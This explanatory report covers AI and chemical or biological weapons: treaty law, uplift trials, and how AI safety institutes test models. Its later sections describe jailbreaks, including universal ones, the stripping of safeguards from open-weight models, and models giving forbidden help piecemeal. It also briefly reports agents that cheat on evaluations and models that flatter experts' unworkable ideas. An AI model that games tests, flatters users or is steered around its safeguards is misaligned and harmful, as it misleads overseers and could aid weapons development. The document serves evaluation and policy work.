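# AI safety institutes and international bodies against chemical and biological misuse of AI

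## What do the treaties forbid, and which organisations are involved?

Two treaties ban chemical and biological weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, bans weapons that kill or injure through the toxic action of chemicals. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague carries out its inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, bans weapons made from microbes, other biological agents and toxins, and has no inspectors. The CWC has 193 member states; Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are not members. The BWC reached 190 members when Comoros and Kiribati joined in 2025, according to *Biological weapons and health security threats*, a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

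Much of the knowledge behind chemical and biological weapons is ordinary chemistry and biology, which artificial intelligence (AI) systems now handle with some skill. Since 2023, several governments have set up AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that test advanced AI models. Some of these tests check whether a model would help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. The institutes and the treaty organisations developed separately, with different legal bases and different kinds of experts.

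### The bans and the general purpose criterion

Both treaties define what is forbidden by its purpose rather than relying on a list of substances. Under Article II of the CWC, toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients for making them) are chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and even then the types and quantities must fit the purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement, including domestic riot control. Article I of the BWC similarly bans agents and toxins whose type or amount has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes".

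The CWC's three schedules list the chemicals that members must declare and mostly determine which sites inspectors visit, but they do not limit what the treaty bans. Chlorine is the standard example, and *New Perspectives on the Fight against Chemical Weapons* also uses it. Chlorine is on no schedule because industry needs it in bulk, yet the treaty forbids governments from using it to harm people.

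The criterion covers newly designed molecules. In his part of Reinhold, Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence, Non-Proliferation and Disarmament* (2025), Marc-Michael Blum, a former head of the OPCW's laboratory, describes how researchers at a drug-discovery company took software that normally searched for compounds of low toxicity and had it search for high toxicity. It proposed some 40,000 molecules, most of them previously unidentified and so on no schedule. A molecule that exists only as a structure in a file is not a toxic chemical, and so is not a chemical weapon under Article II. Once a laboratory makes some, whether it is a chemical weapon depends on purpose and quantity. A few milligrams made to test an antidote are lawful, but the same amount is a chemical weapon if the maker means to poison someone with it, even if the molecule is on no schedule.

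The ban can also apply before anyone makes anything. Article I forbids a state to "develop" chemical weapons, so a government that ran such software to find one would already be in breach. Blum argues that developing and producing chemical weapons violates the treaty "whether or not it is supported by AI". Such a breach would be hard to prove, however. The company's researchers had the peaceful purpose of demonstrating a risk, but a weapons programme might hold much the same files.

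A chemical that is missing from the schedules is harder to monitor. Attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018, which was illegal even though no schedule listed that family of chemicals at the time. Member states agreed in November 2019 to list the Novichoks, and the change took effect in June 2020. Design work is even harder to monitor. *Rethinking Chemical Weapons Governance in the Age of AI*, a commentary by Onzila Aziz in Modern Diplomacy, points out that the CWC relies on declarations and site inspections, while someone with a computer can design a molecule anywhere, without a laboratory.

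Both the CWC and the BWC cover toxins, the poisons that living things produce. Ricin, a plant toxin, is one of only two toxins on the CWC's schedules. Both treaties allow a medical laboratory to keep a trace of it for research, and both forbid a state to stockpile it as a weapon. Because ricin is on Schedule 1, the strictest of the CWC's three schedules, a member state may hold it only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. The state may hold no more than one tonne of all Schedule 1 chemicals combined, and must declare the facilities that make more than small amounts. The BWC has no system for tracking ricin stocks or inspecting the sites that hold them.

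Both treaties would still cover a toxin designed by software or produced in engineered cells. The BWC covers toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", and the CWC has a nearly identical phrase. *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (Alexanian, Berman and colleagues, 2026) reports that an OPCW expert group that met between 2011 and 2013 took "production by synthesis" to mean "any process designed for the formation of a chemical substance".

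The criterion is weakest where the permitted purposes are vaguely defined. Blum expects governments to be more interested in irritants and incapacitating drugs than in new nerve agents, because they could pass the work off as riot control or pharmaceutical research. Alexander Ghionis (2025), of the University of Sussex, warns that without careful oversight, some uses of AI may blur the line between permitted and prohibited activities and gradually make doubtful practices seem normal.

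### The OPCW and the Implementation Support Unit

The OPCW's member states meet every year as the Conference of the States Parties and elect an Executive Council of 41 states, which supervises the work between sessions. A Technical Secretariat under a Director-General runs daily operations. Its inspectors check declarations against what they find at chemical plants and military sites. A Scientific Advisory Board of independent experts advises the Director-General on new science, and the OPCW (2026) has published a report by the board's temporary working group on AI. Samples go to Designated Laboratories, which are national laboratories that have passed the OPCW's proficiency tests and analyse material independently of one another.

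Every CWC member must also designate a National Authority, the office that carries out the treaty at home and deals with the OPCW in The Hague. India's, the National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention, also publishes a plain guide to the treaty's articles. The National Authority matters for AI because it is the only part of the CWC system inside the government of each country where developers work.

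The BWC has an Implementation Support Unit, a few staff in Geneva within the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). The unit prepares meetings, collects the reports that members exchange and helps states with national laws. It has no laboratory and no mandate to investigate, because the treaty's negotiators included no verification system and later attempts to add one failed. A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations under Article V or complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI. The treaty provides no other responses, according to *Biological Weapons*, an analysis from the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy.

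### What an AI safety institute is

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. The United Kingdom founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and has since renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The United States announced an institute in the same month and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Such institutes combine machine-learning engineers with specialists in fields such as chemistry, biology and computer security. They often get access to a model before its release, mostly by agreement with the developer, and try to find out what someone with bad intentions could do with it.

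Most institutes cannot demand documents, withhold a licence or impose a fine as a regulator can, and a developer who disagrees with their findings may release the model anyway. The European Union's AI Office is a partial exception, since it works alongside the institutes and also enforces the EU's AI Act against makers of general-purpose models. Institutes differ even more from treaty bodies. The OPCW, which gets its authority from the consent of 193 states, checks whether states keep their promises and has no authority to examine a company's model. An institute answers to one government and examines companies' products. Other governments are free to ignore its results, and it has no authority to find that a state has broken the CWC or the BWC.

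### Two kinds of AI tool

Most public discussion concerns general-purpose language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train them on vast amounts of text, and they can explain, plan, translate and write code on almost any subject. An agent is such a model connected to other software and allowed to carry out a long series of steps with little supervision.

Design tools are specialised models trained on protein structures, genetic sequences or chemical reactions. They propose or predict molecules, proteins, sequences or synthesis routes, and their output may mean little to people without scientific training. A paper summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute distinguishes biological design tools from language models and relates the distinction to past weapons programmes that had equipment but may have lacked expertise. A language model could help people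 in that position by explaining what experts already know, whereas a design tool could produce something that no expert has seen and no treaty schedule lists. Agents weaken the distinction because they may be able to run design tools for users who could not do so alone.

### Whether the treaties reach AI

Neither treaty mentions AI. Alexanian and colleagues, writing about synthetic DNA, argue that this kind of omission does not matter, because the wording on origin and method of production is open-ended, both treaties provide for regular reviews of new science, and international law applies to new technologies unless a treaty excludes them. They find this last principle in the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. BWC members declared in 2011 that Article I applies to developments in the life sciences and in "other fields of science relevant to the Convention".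 The reasoning applies well to AI as a means of developing a weapon, but less well to AI as an object, because a model, unlike DNA, is not a physical material that can be a component of a biological agent.

Two papers published in November 2025 by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US foundation, reach opposite conclusions about the BWC's definition of biological weapons, which is based on intent. Bijl, Cürük and Ding (2025), in *The INTENT Framework*, call the definition resilient and future-proof. *Redefining Biological Weapons* (2025) argues that technology is outpacing it, creating an "accountability vacuum". In UNODA's *The Biological Weapons Convention at 50* (2025), the political scientist Mely Caballero-Anthony takes a view closer to the second, that the present provisions do not comprehensively address synthetic biology or dual-use research (research usable for both peaceful and harmful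 ends). These views differ partly because a ban can cover every hostile use of a technology and still give governments almost no guidance on what to do about it.

### Whether a model could be a prohibited item

A trained model does not fit easily into either treaty's definition of a weapon. Besides toxic chemicals, Article II of the CWC covers munitions and devices built to release them, and equipment "specifically designed for use directly in connection with the employment" of those munitions. Article I of the BWC covers "weapons, equipment or means of delivery designed to use such agents" for hostile purposes. Both equipment clauses concern using an agent, whereas a model that answers questions or proposes molecules helps, at most, with making one. Software written to steer a drone as it releases a chemical would fit better, provided that "equipment" includes software. Neither treaty defines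 the word, and export-control lists commonly put software in a category of its own, which suggests that it is not equipment. A data centre does not fit the CWC's definition of a production facility either, since that definition depends on equipment whose "material flows" would contain the chemical.

*The LLM Mirage* (2026) interprets weapons law more broadly, arguing that the law of armed conflict covers AI systems because it applies based on a weapon's effects and how it is used, whatever its physical form. The argument rests partly on Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to review new weapons for legality. Lawyers already disagree about how Article 36 applies to software. Reinhold and colleagues report that some would review a decision-support system if it is integral to military decision-making, while others would do so only if the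 state has chosen to extend its reviews that far.

Even the wider view does not bring AI models themselves under the CWC or the BWC, because the treaties' definitions begin with a chemical or biological agent. The more convincing reading is that the treaties apply to what a state does with a model. A government that trains a model in order to create a banned weapon is developing that weapon, and the model is evidence of the breach.

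### What a state that hosts AI developers may owe

Both treaties bind states, and a company has duties only where national law creates them. The question for a country with AI developers is therefore what the treaties require the country itself to do.

Under Article I of the CWC, a state may never "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the treaty forbids. The wording of Article III of the BWC is narrower. It bans transfers to "any recipient whatsoever", but its clause on assistance names only "any State, group of States or international organizations". Review conferences have since declared that the article covers recipients below the level of the state, which reduces the difference between the treaties.

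Scholars disagree about whether a government must intend to facilitate a wrongful act, or only know about it, for its help to count as assistance. The 2001 articles on state responsibility from the UN's International Law Commission require knowledge of the circumstances when one state aids another's wrongful act, and the commission's commentary also requires intent to facilitate the act. Under either standard, a government that merely hosts the maker of a general-purpose model is not assisting an unknown user who abuses it. The standards matter more if a government's own institute finds that a model gives serious help with weapons and the government then pays for its release. There is at least an argument that this is assistance if knowledge is enough, but very little argument if the law requires intent.

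The duty to legislate probably matters more. Article VII of the CWC requires each member to make it a crime for people and companies under its jurisdiction to do what the treaty forbids states to do, and to apply that law to its nationals abroad. India's Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000 (reproduced by the legal database Indian Kanoon) goes further by covering foreign branches and subsidiaries of Indian companies. The BWC has weaker machinery than the CWC but more explicit language on prevention. Its Article IV requires members to take "any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent" the development and acquisition of the banned items.

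On a narrow reading, a state has done enough if it criminalises making a chemical or biological weapon, or helping someone make one, whatever software the culprit used. Alexanian and colleagues read the duty more broadly for DNA. They argue that states must control access to it, and should therefore have suppliers screen both orders and customers. By analogy, a state would have to make AI developers test their models and maintain safeguards such as refusals and monitoring. State practice gives this analogy little support. Alexanian and colleagues found that every country they knew to have DNA-synthesis companies controls exports of genetic material, but that few expressly control its transfer at home. It is hard to show that governments have accepted a duty over software when their controls are this uneven for a material that the treaties plainly cover. Any such measure must also leave room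 for peaceful science, which both treaties protect.

Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, binds all UN members, including those outside the two conventions. It requires them to have "appropriate effective laws" to stop non-state actors acquiring these weapons, and to control related materials. It defines those materials to include technology that could be used to design the weapons, if a relevant treaty or arrangement covers it or a state has put it on a national control list. A government could therefore bring a design tool within its 1540 controls by adding it to that list.

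Some domestic law already addresses these risks. The EU's AI Act names chemical and biological risks among the possible "systemic risks" of powerful models. However, Gunnar Jeremias, a researcher on biological arms control, observes that European AI rules grew out of data protection and have little to do with security, and that there are still very few specific legal norms on AI at any level.

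## How far does AI help someone make such weapons?

Researchers use the term "uplift" for the help that AI gives with a harmful task, and they measure it by comparing people who use an AI system with people who have only the tools that existed before. A chatbot that repeats a textbook gives no uplift to someone who can already read that textbook. Most public evidence comes from biology. Making a toxic chemical is a different job from growing a virus, so results in one field are weak evidence about the other.

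### A drug-discovery model turned to poisons

The first demonstration to attract wide attention was a chemistry experiment that Fabio Urbina and colleagues published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022. In this experiment, which Blum describes, drug-discovery software searched for toxic molecules. The search took under six hours, according to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, and the results included known chemical warfare agents and new structures with higher predicted toxicity.

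The researchers made none of these molecules. The known agents among the results suggest that the search was moving towards dangerous compounds, but the toxicity of the new ones was only predicted. Nobody tested whether a chemist could synthesise them, whether they would survive storage, or whether anyone could produce and disperse enough to cause harm. The experiment did show that specialists needed little effort to turn a medical tool into one for finding toxic molecules.

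Most attackers also do not need a new poison, because chemists have known for decades of substances lethal enough for any attack. The hard part has been making and using them. An unlisted molecule is more useful to a government that wants to evade inspectors.

### A laboratory trial with novices

The most direct evidence on biology comes from a trial that Active Site, a non-profit, ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off.

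Participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to pick from the inventory. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had submitted them.

Three of the tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus) made up the core sequence. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the sequence, a difference well within chance.

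So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the actual rates, a trial of this size had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The results on partial progress favour AI somewhat more. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider and statistically significant. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 procedural steps the team tracked.

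Because completion rates were low, the team then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes a moderate hindrance, no effect, and a benefit of up to about two and a half times, although the estimated probability of some benefit was 85.5%. This analysis deserves less weight than the main result because the team had not planned it beforehand. It also covers only single tasks, which are easier than a whole project.

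Participants in the trial had some advantages over a real attacker. They had an equipped laboratory and a stocked inventory, and they never had to buy materials or combine the separate tasks into one project. In other ways they were more restricted, since they were not allowed to study at home and had only four hours of training in using language models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but Hong and colleagues state that the funders had no authority over its design.

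### Why the AI group did no better

Many biologists would expect novices to fail because they lack tacit knowledge, the skill that comes only from practice, such as recognising by eye that cells are unhealthy. The trial offers some support for this. Both groups named YouTube, where they could watch someone do the work, as their most useful resource. Heavy users of the language models also did no better at growing cells than light users.

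Bad advice from the models was also a large part of the problem. In the DNA task, the AI group asked for materials sooner but was right no more often, because the models often gave wrong sequences and reagents. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". RAND, a US research organisation, and SecureBio, a non-profit that develops biosecurity tests, analysed the participants' transcripts. Their analysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice and concluded that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier.

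The two explanations lead to different forecasts. Better written advice from AI will not give people hands-on skill, at least until someone finds a better way to teach technique. Developers are already correcting wrong advice, however. A chart by Rodriguez and colleagues shows accuracy rising between mid-2025 and 2026, with a 2026 model choosing the right materials and method where a mid-2025 model chose the wrong ones. Torres has also said that newer models seem less likely to invent plausible but faulty sequences.

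The trial therefore cannot show how much 2026 models help a novice. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, and expect both the models and people's skill in using them to improve. Four new frontier models (the most advanced of their time) appeared in the six months Active Site took to publish. Better advice would probably raise the success rate, but only an experiment in which people do the lab work can show by how much. Active Site planned a follow-up trial for later in 2026.

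Written tests are a poor substitute for laboratory trials. METR (2026), a group that measures what AI systems can do, notes that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Participants in the trial had access to models of that generation, but this barely changed the core results. On the same kind of test, Hindustan Times reports, experts averaged 22%, novices with AI 28%, and the latest models on their own between 55% and 61%. These figures come from different studies, so the comparison is rough, but novices seem not to benefit from much of a model's knowledge. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* also cautions that tests built on images from published papers may miss the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory results.

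### Trained users, agents and design tools

People with scientific training may gain more than novices, because they can ask precise questions and notice a wrong answer. In a test by Anthropic, PhD-level biologists who used its models worked much faster and wrote better protocols for complex virology experiments than those who had only the internet. Yet every protocol contained errors that would have made the experiment fail. The models also tended to encourage an expert's unworkable idea instead of challenging it.

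Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) found similarly mixed results in *LabBench*, which tested AI agents without human partners. They gave five agents the records of real drug-discovery and genomics projects up to a decision point and asked what experiment should come next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. The test has only 20 tasks, with one attempt at each, and agents lose marks for sensible choices that the real laboratory did not make. The agents did better after a one-sentence hint, which suggests that they had the knowledge but did not see when to apply it. Such hints would mostly have to come from a trained user.

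Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI agents choose and use biological design tools in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* They asked seven models which biological tool suits which job. Many scored around 80% when the question described a function, such as designing a protein, but all did worse when it described a realistic research scenario. The researchers then had agents operate two tools. Most could perform the basic operations, though not consistently, and they often failed because of ordinary data-handling errors. Adding biological detail to the instructions did not reliably help.

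AI is also beginning to help with physical laboratory work. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a language model wrote the control scripts for a laboratory robot that carried out a routine DNA-assembly task, and all three attempts succeeded once the model had corrected errors in its code. People supplied the materials, and the test did not show how a model would cope with an experiment that goes wrong for biological reasons.

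### The developers' own thresholds

AI companies publish levels of dangerous capability at which they promise stronger safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework puts biology and chemistry in one category. A model is rated "High" if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat, and "Critical" if, among other things, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI first applied the High rating in July 2025, to a system called ChatGPT agent. OpenAI called the rating a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

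Anthropic took a similar step in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stronger protections because it could no longer rule out that they were needed. It now has separate thresholds for known and novel weapons, and treats its strongest models as having reached the threshold for known weapons. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a report on its tests of the models, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not reached the threshold for novel weapons, but accepted that without safeguards it could significantly help well-resourced groups.

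Each company wrote its own thresholds and decided whether its models had reached them. Outside experts contributed to the tests. When Anthropic asked biologists to plan a catastrophic agent with an earlier Mythos model, for example, human evaluators found flaws in even the best plans. UK AISI has also produced evidence of its own, reporting in December 2025 that major models could reliably write protocols for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments. That supports the companies' caution about what their models know, but the institute was not ruling on either company's threshold. (How institutes run such tests is the subject of the next section.)

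Outsiders have more reason to ask for the evidence behind a rating when it places a model below the next threshold, because that rating spares the company further precautions. A company has little reason to exaggerate when it declares a threshold reached, since it then takes on costs and annoys some customers with refusals.

Some experts whom companies hire as testers think the risk is already serious. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) relays a New York Times report in which David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, said a chatbot had volunteered answers to questions he "hadn't thought to ask". The company then added safeguards, which he considered insufficient. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that such answers reflect public information and do not enable real-world harm. This is hard to reconcile with their statements that they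 could not rule out giving serious help to novices, unless they mean that a single alarming answer matters less than weeks of assistance. An uplift study would still have to test what a person could do with the answers that alarmed Relman.

### Is chemistry tested less than biology?

A combined category such as OpenAI's can hide a difference between biology and chemistry. osint4cbrne's *Mind the Chemical Gap*, a newsletter essay, argues that developers use biological tests as a stand-in for both, so a rise in chemical capability could go unnoticed. It argues that the ingredients, supply chains and signs of production differ so much that a biological score is a poor guide to chemical risk. Developers had a sensible reason to concentrate on biology, since pathogens, unlike chemicals, can spread from person to person.

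The essay lists several tests of chemical knowledge, including ChemSafetyBench, which has more than 30,000 items. They measure whether a model knows dangerous chemistry, can reason about it, or refuses to discuss it. The essay cites no chemical counterpart to the Active Site trial, in which people do practical work with and without AI. Such studies may exist, and governments or companies may hold unpublished ones, but the public debate draws far more on biological trials.

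However, the essay relies too heavily on the OPCW. It presents the organisation's March 2026 report on AI as an official acknowledgement that chemical risk is undertested, but the commentary it cites for this dates from November 2025, before the report appeared. The claim that chemical risk is undertested is plausible without that endorsement. The Active Site trial tested biological work, so its 5.2% and 6.6% figures are not findings about chemical weapons. A pathogen multiplies once someone has grown it, whereas a chemical attacker must make every gram, so buying ingredients and producing the agent in quantity matter more for chemical weapons. The biological trials did not test whether AI helps with those steps.

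### Materials, skill and delivery

In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads the organisation's work on AI and biotechnology, calls getting information from a model "one small step" towards an attack. The attacker must still obtain materials, build and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. Two months earlier, when RAND (2026) announced a defence strategy she had led, she said AI was lowering the "technical, operational and motivational barriers" to biological attack. The two statements are compatible because lower barriers can still stop most people.

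Lack of information is the barrier that has weakened most. Models now collect and combine scattered sources in seconds, which saves work even if, as sceptics used to object, they only repeat what a search engine would find. Refusals hold back some users of commercial chatbots but do much less to stop users of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Guerra's team found that several open-weight models were comparable in capability to frontier models and that their safeguards were cheap and easy to remove.

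The need for practical skill has remained a stronger barrier. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who has recorded oral histories of cold war weapons programmes, argues that a user who needs a model's help cannot tell when the help is bad. The Active Site trial supports her argument as of 2025, but the argument weakens as models make fewer mistakes. It also applies less to a trained biologist, who can catch some of the errors.

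There is less evidence about materials and delivery. The Active Site trial left out the purchase of materials, and a language model cannot supply them, although it can help someone find sellers or divide work among contractors. Suppliers that screen DNA orders therefore remain an obstacle, whatever information a model provides. According to Hindustan Times, no published study has examined whether AI could help someone sustain production long enough to make a weapon at scale. A full test would probably break the BWC. The argument that these barriers matter rests mainly on history. For example, the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained chemists, but its 1995 attack on the Tokyo underground killed far fewer people than it had hoped.

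Motive is a further limit, because few people want to commit mass murder. As Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out, those who do seldom have the scientific expertise. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, fears that AI will give that expertise to people who have only the motive. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift in laboratory skill, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. If that judgement is right, other barriers would still stop many of the people whom AI had made competent.

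How much AI helps depends on the attacker. A novice working alone still faces every barrier, and there is no sign in the trial evidence that mid-2025 models removed them. A state programme can hire experts and buy equipment, so AI would mainly save it time or suggest designs that its own scientists had missed. AI may matter most to people in between, who have some training and a laboratory but not a full team. Researchers have studied this group the least in laboratory experiments.

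## How do AI safety institutes test models for this risk?

Active Site needed months to run its laboratory trial and publish the results. A government institute that receives a model shortly before release has much less time, so it relies mainly on written questions, probing by experts and attacks on the model's safeguards. It has to combine these methods because none of them alone is enough to determine whether a model would help someone make a chemical or biological weapon.

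### Getting access to the model

Anyone can test a released chatbot through its public interface, but if the model refuses a question about a toxin, the tester learns only that the safeguards worked, not whether it could have answered. Institutes therefore ask developers for copies with weaker safeguards or none. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that includes CAISI, said in a May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, that developers "frequently" supply CAISI with such copies. In a March briefing, NIST (2026) said that companies also waive their terms of service for CAISI so that it can attack their safeguards.

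Removing safeguards is complicated because most commercial models have two layers of them. Developers train the model to refuse some requests, and they also run separate filters that check what users ask and what the model answers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a study of a Chinese model, also measured the capabilities of three American models for comparison, with their filters switched off but their trained refusals left in place. In a test of weapons-related knowledge, those refusals could make a model look less capable than it is.

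Institutes can test open-weight models without anyone's permission. For example, CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers.

A test result applies only to the version of the model that the institute tested. A developer may keep training a model after handing over an early copy, or change its filters on the day of release. CAISI's agreements therefore also provide for tests after release.

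### Question sets

The cheapest test is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a marking scheme. Software can run a model through hundreds of questions overnight and repeat the test for every new release. UK AISI reported in May 2024 that several models answered more than 600 expert-written chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with PhD-level training. Its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 found that the best models scored up to 90% higher than PhD-level experts on questions about fixing failed laboratory experiments. The 90% figure compares the models' scores with the experts' and is not the share of questions the models answered correctly.

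Institutes keep their weapons-related questions secret. A well-chosen question can be an information hazard because it reveals which problems matter. Secrecy also stops developers from training a model on the answers, deliberately or by accident. CAISI (2026) evaluated the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. The model matched American models about two months old on the benchmarks its developer had chosen, but was about eight months behind on CAISI's own selection, which included unpublished tests.

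The eight-month figure is weak evidence about chemical or biological risk, because none of the published tests behind it concerned weapons. CAISI gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model answers correctly with probability σ(θ − δ). The function σ turns any number into a probability, and σ(0) is one half, so a model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has an even chance of answering it correctly. CAISI fitted these values to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to computer security, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

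In the natural sciences, the field closest to this risk, DeepSeek V4 Pro was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an American model released about two months earlier. DeepSeek scored 74% and 90% on two general science benchmarks, while Claude scored 72% and 91%. DeepSeek was much further behind in abstract reasoning and on CAISI's own software engineering test. The overall score is therefore a poor guide to how soon an open-weight model will match a closed one in biology.

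Benchmarks are better at ruling out risk than at proving it. A model that fails basic questions about cell culture, even with its refusals removed, is unlikely to guide someone through a project, but one that passes may still be of little use to a novice, as Active Site's participants found. Scores can also mislead when the model works as an agent with access to software. NIST's March briefing mentions CAISI research on agents that cheat on standardised evaluations to score higher.

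### Expert red-teaming

In red-teaming, specialists act as attackers and try to get dangerous help from a model over a long conversation. Signature Science (2025), a Texas contractor, says its red-teamers, who are experts in chemical and biological threats, check whether the model's scientific information is accurate and flag answers that are hard to find elsewhere and would let someone do harmful work at an expert's level. CAISI selected the company in October 2025 to develop chemical and biological benchmarks, and can place up to $3 million in orders.

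Testing a model through conversation matters because it may refuse a direct request and then give the same help in pieces. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a November 2026 paper in which Anthropic argued that single-prompt tests and refusal rates can miss this behaviour. A human expert can try a different approach, follow up on a vague answer and notice when a model gives important information it wasn't asked for.

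One serious finding proves that a problem exists, but finding none in two weeks is only weak evidence of safety, because another team might have asked better questions. Experts may also get more out of a model than novices would, and so overstate the danger from novices. Specialists can disagree about whether an answer goes beyond the published literature, so the result depends partly on whom the institute hires.

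Governments have an advantage over companies in testing because whether a model's answer would work may depend on what a state learned in an old weapons programme, and a company's testers cannot lawfully see those records. The May 2026 agreements allow CAISI to arrange tests in classified settings, although its founding mandate includes leading "unclassified evaluations". The public is unlikely to see the results of classified tests.

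### Uplift studies with people

An uplift study is the most direct test of what governments care about, but it is also the most expensive and the slowest. Institutes can shorten it by asking participants to write a plan instead of carrying one out. In UK AISI's 2025 report, non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely as those with only the internet to write a feasible protocol for recovering a virus from its genetic sequence.

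That is a far larger effect than Active Site found. Active Site's participants had to carry out the physical work themselves, and writing a plausible protocol was evidently not the step that held them back. A government that saw only the UK figure could overestimate the danger from novices, but if it saw only Active Site's, it could overlook how much planning AI now does for people who already have laboratory skills.

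Laboratory studies cannot normally finish before a model's release, so their main use is to calibrate quicker tests. If people did much better with a model that scored highly on a benchmark, an institute has reason to worry about the next model with that score. This calibration is shaky because few trials exist and the models keep changing. No comparable laboratory trial for chemical weapons has been made public, so institutes depend even more on expert judgement in that area.

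### Testing the safeguards

Once an institute knows what a model can do, it tests how easily a member of the public could use that ability. Testers first count how often the released version answers requests that it should refuse. They then try jailbreaks, which are ways of wording or arranging a request so that the safeguards fail. The most worrying kind is a universal jailbreak, which an attacker needs to find only once because it works across many requests.

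UK AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, but the effort required has grown. In its December 2025 report, the institute compared two models released six months apart. Its experts needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first and more than seven hours in the second. This shows that developers can make attacks slower, but seven hours is not much for a determined group with the right skills. The test also provides little information about how long amateurs would need, since they might take weeks or might copy a published method.

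CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 contains a rare published test of biological safeguards. The model answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models, but less often than other Chinese models. The test scored compliance and detail, not accuracy, so a confident wrong answer counted as much as a correct one. GLM-5.2 ran without outer filters, as it would for someone who had downloaded it, while the American models ran with theirs on. The comparison fairly reflects what users encounter, but it does not isolate how well each developer trained its model to refuse.

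Jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed, but CAISI warns that anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its refusals altogether, so the results are only a lower bound on how easy misuse would be. For such models, capability matters much more than safeguards. The assessment includes a biological test but no equivalent chemical one.

### What happens to the findings

An institute reports to the developer in confidence, and the developer decides what to do. In September 2025, OpenAI said that UK AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in the biological safeguards of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, and that some of these reports led it to change its products and filters. Anthropic said the same month that government testers had found a universal jailbreak against the filters it uses to block help with weapons, and that it had redesigned part of the system instead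 of just patching that weakness.

These are the companies' own accounts, and neither mentions a postponed release. There seems to be no public case of a company withholding a model because an institute found a chemical or biological danger. The institutes may still have influence, since a company might delay a release without giving the reason. But the changes that companies have acknowledged were repairs to safeguards, which cost much less than keeping a finished model off the market.

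The public learns very little about these tests. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, yet most of its detailed reports concern Chinese open-weight models. Some secrecy is justified, because a full account of where a model gave good advice on a pathogen would help the people the tests are meant to stop, and companies would share less if they expected their models' weaknesses to be published. Neither reason justifies withholding which models an institute tested for chemical and biological risk, which methods it used and how long it tested them.

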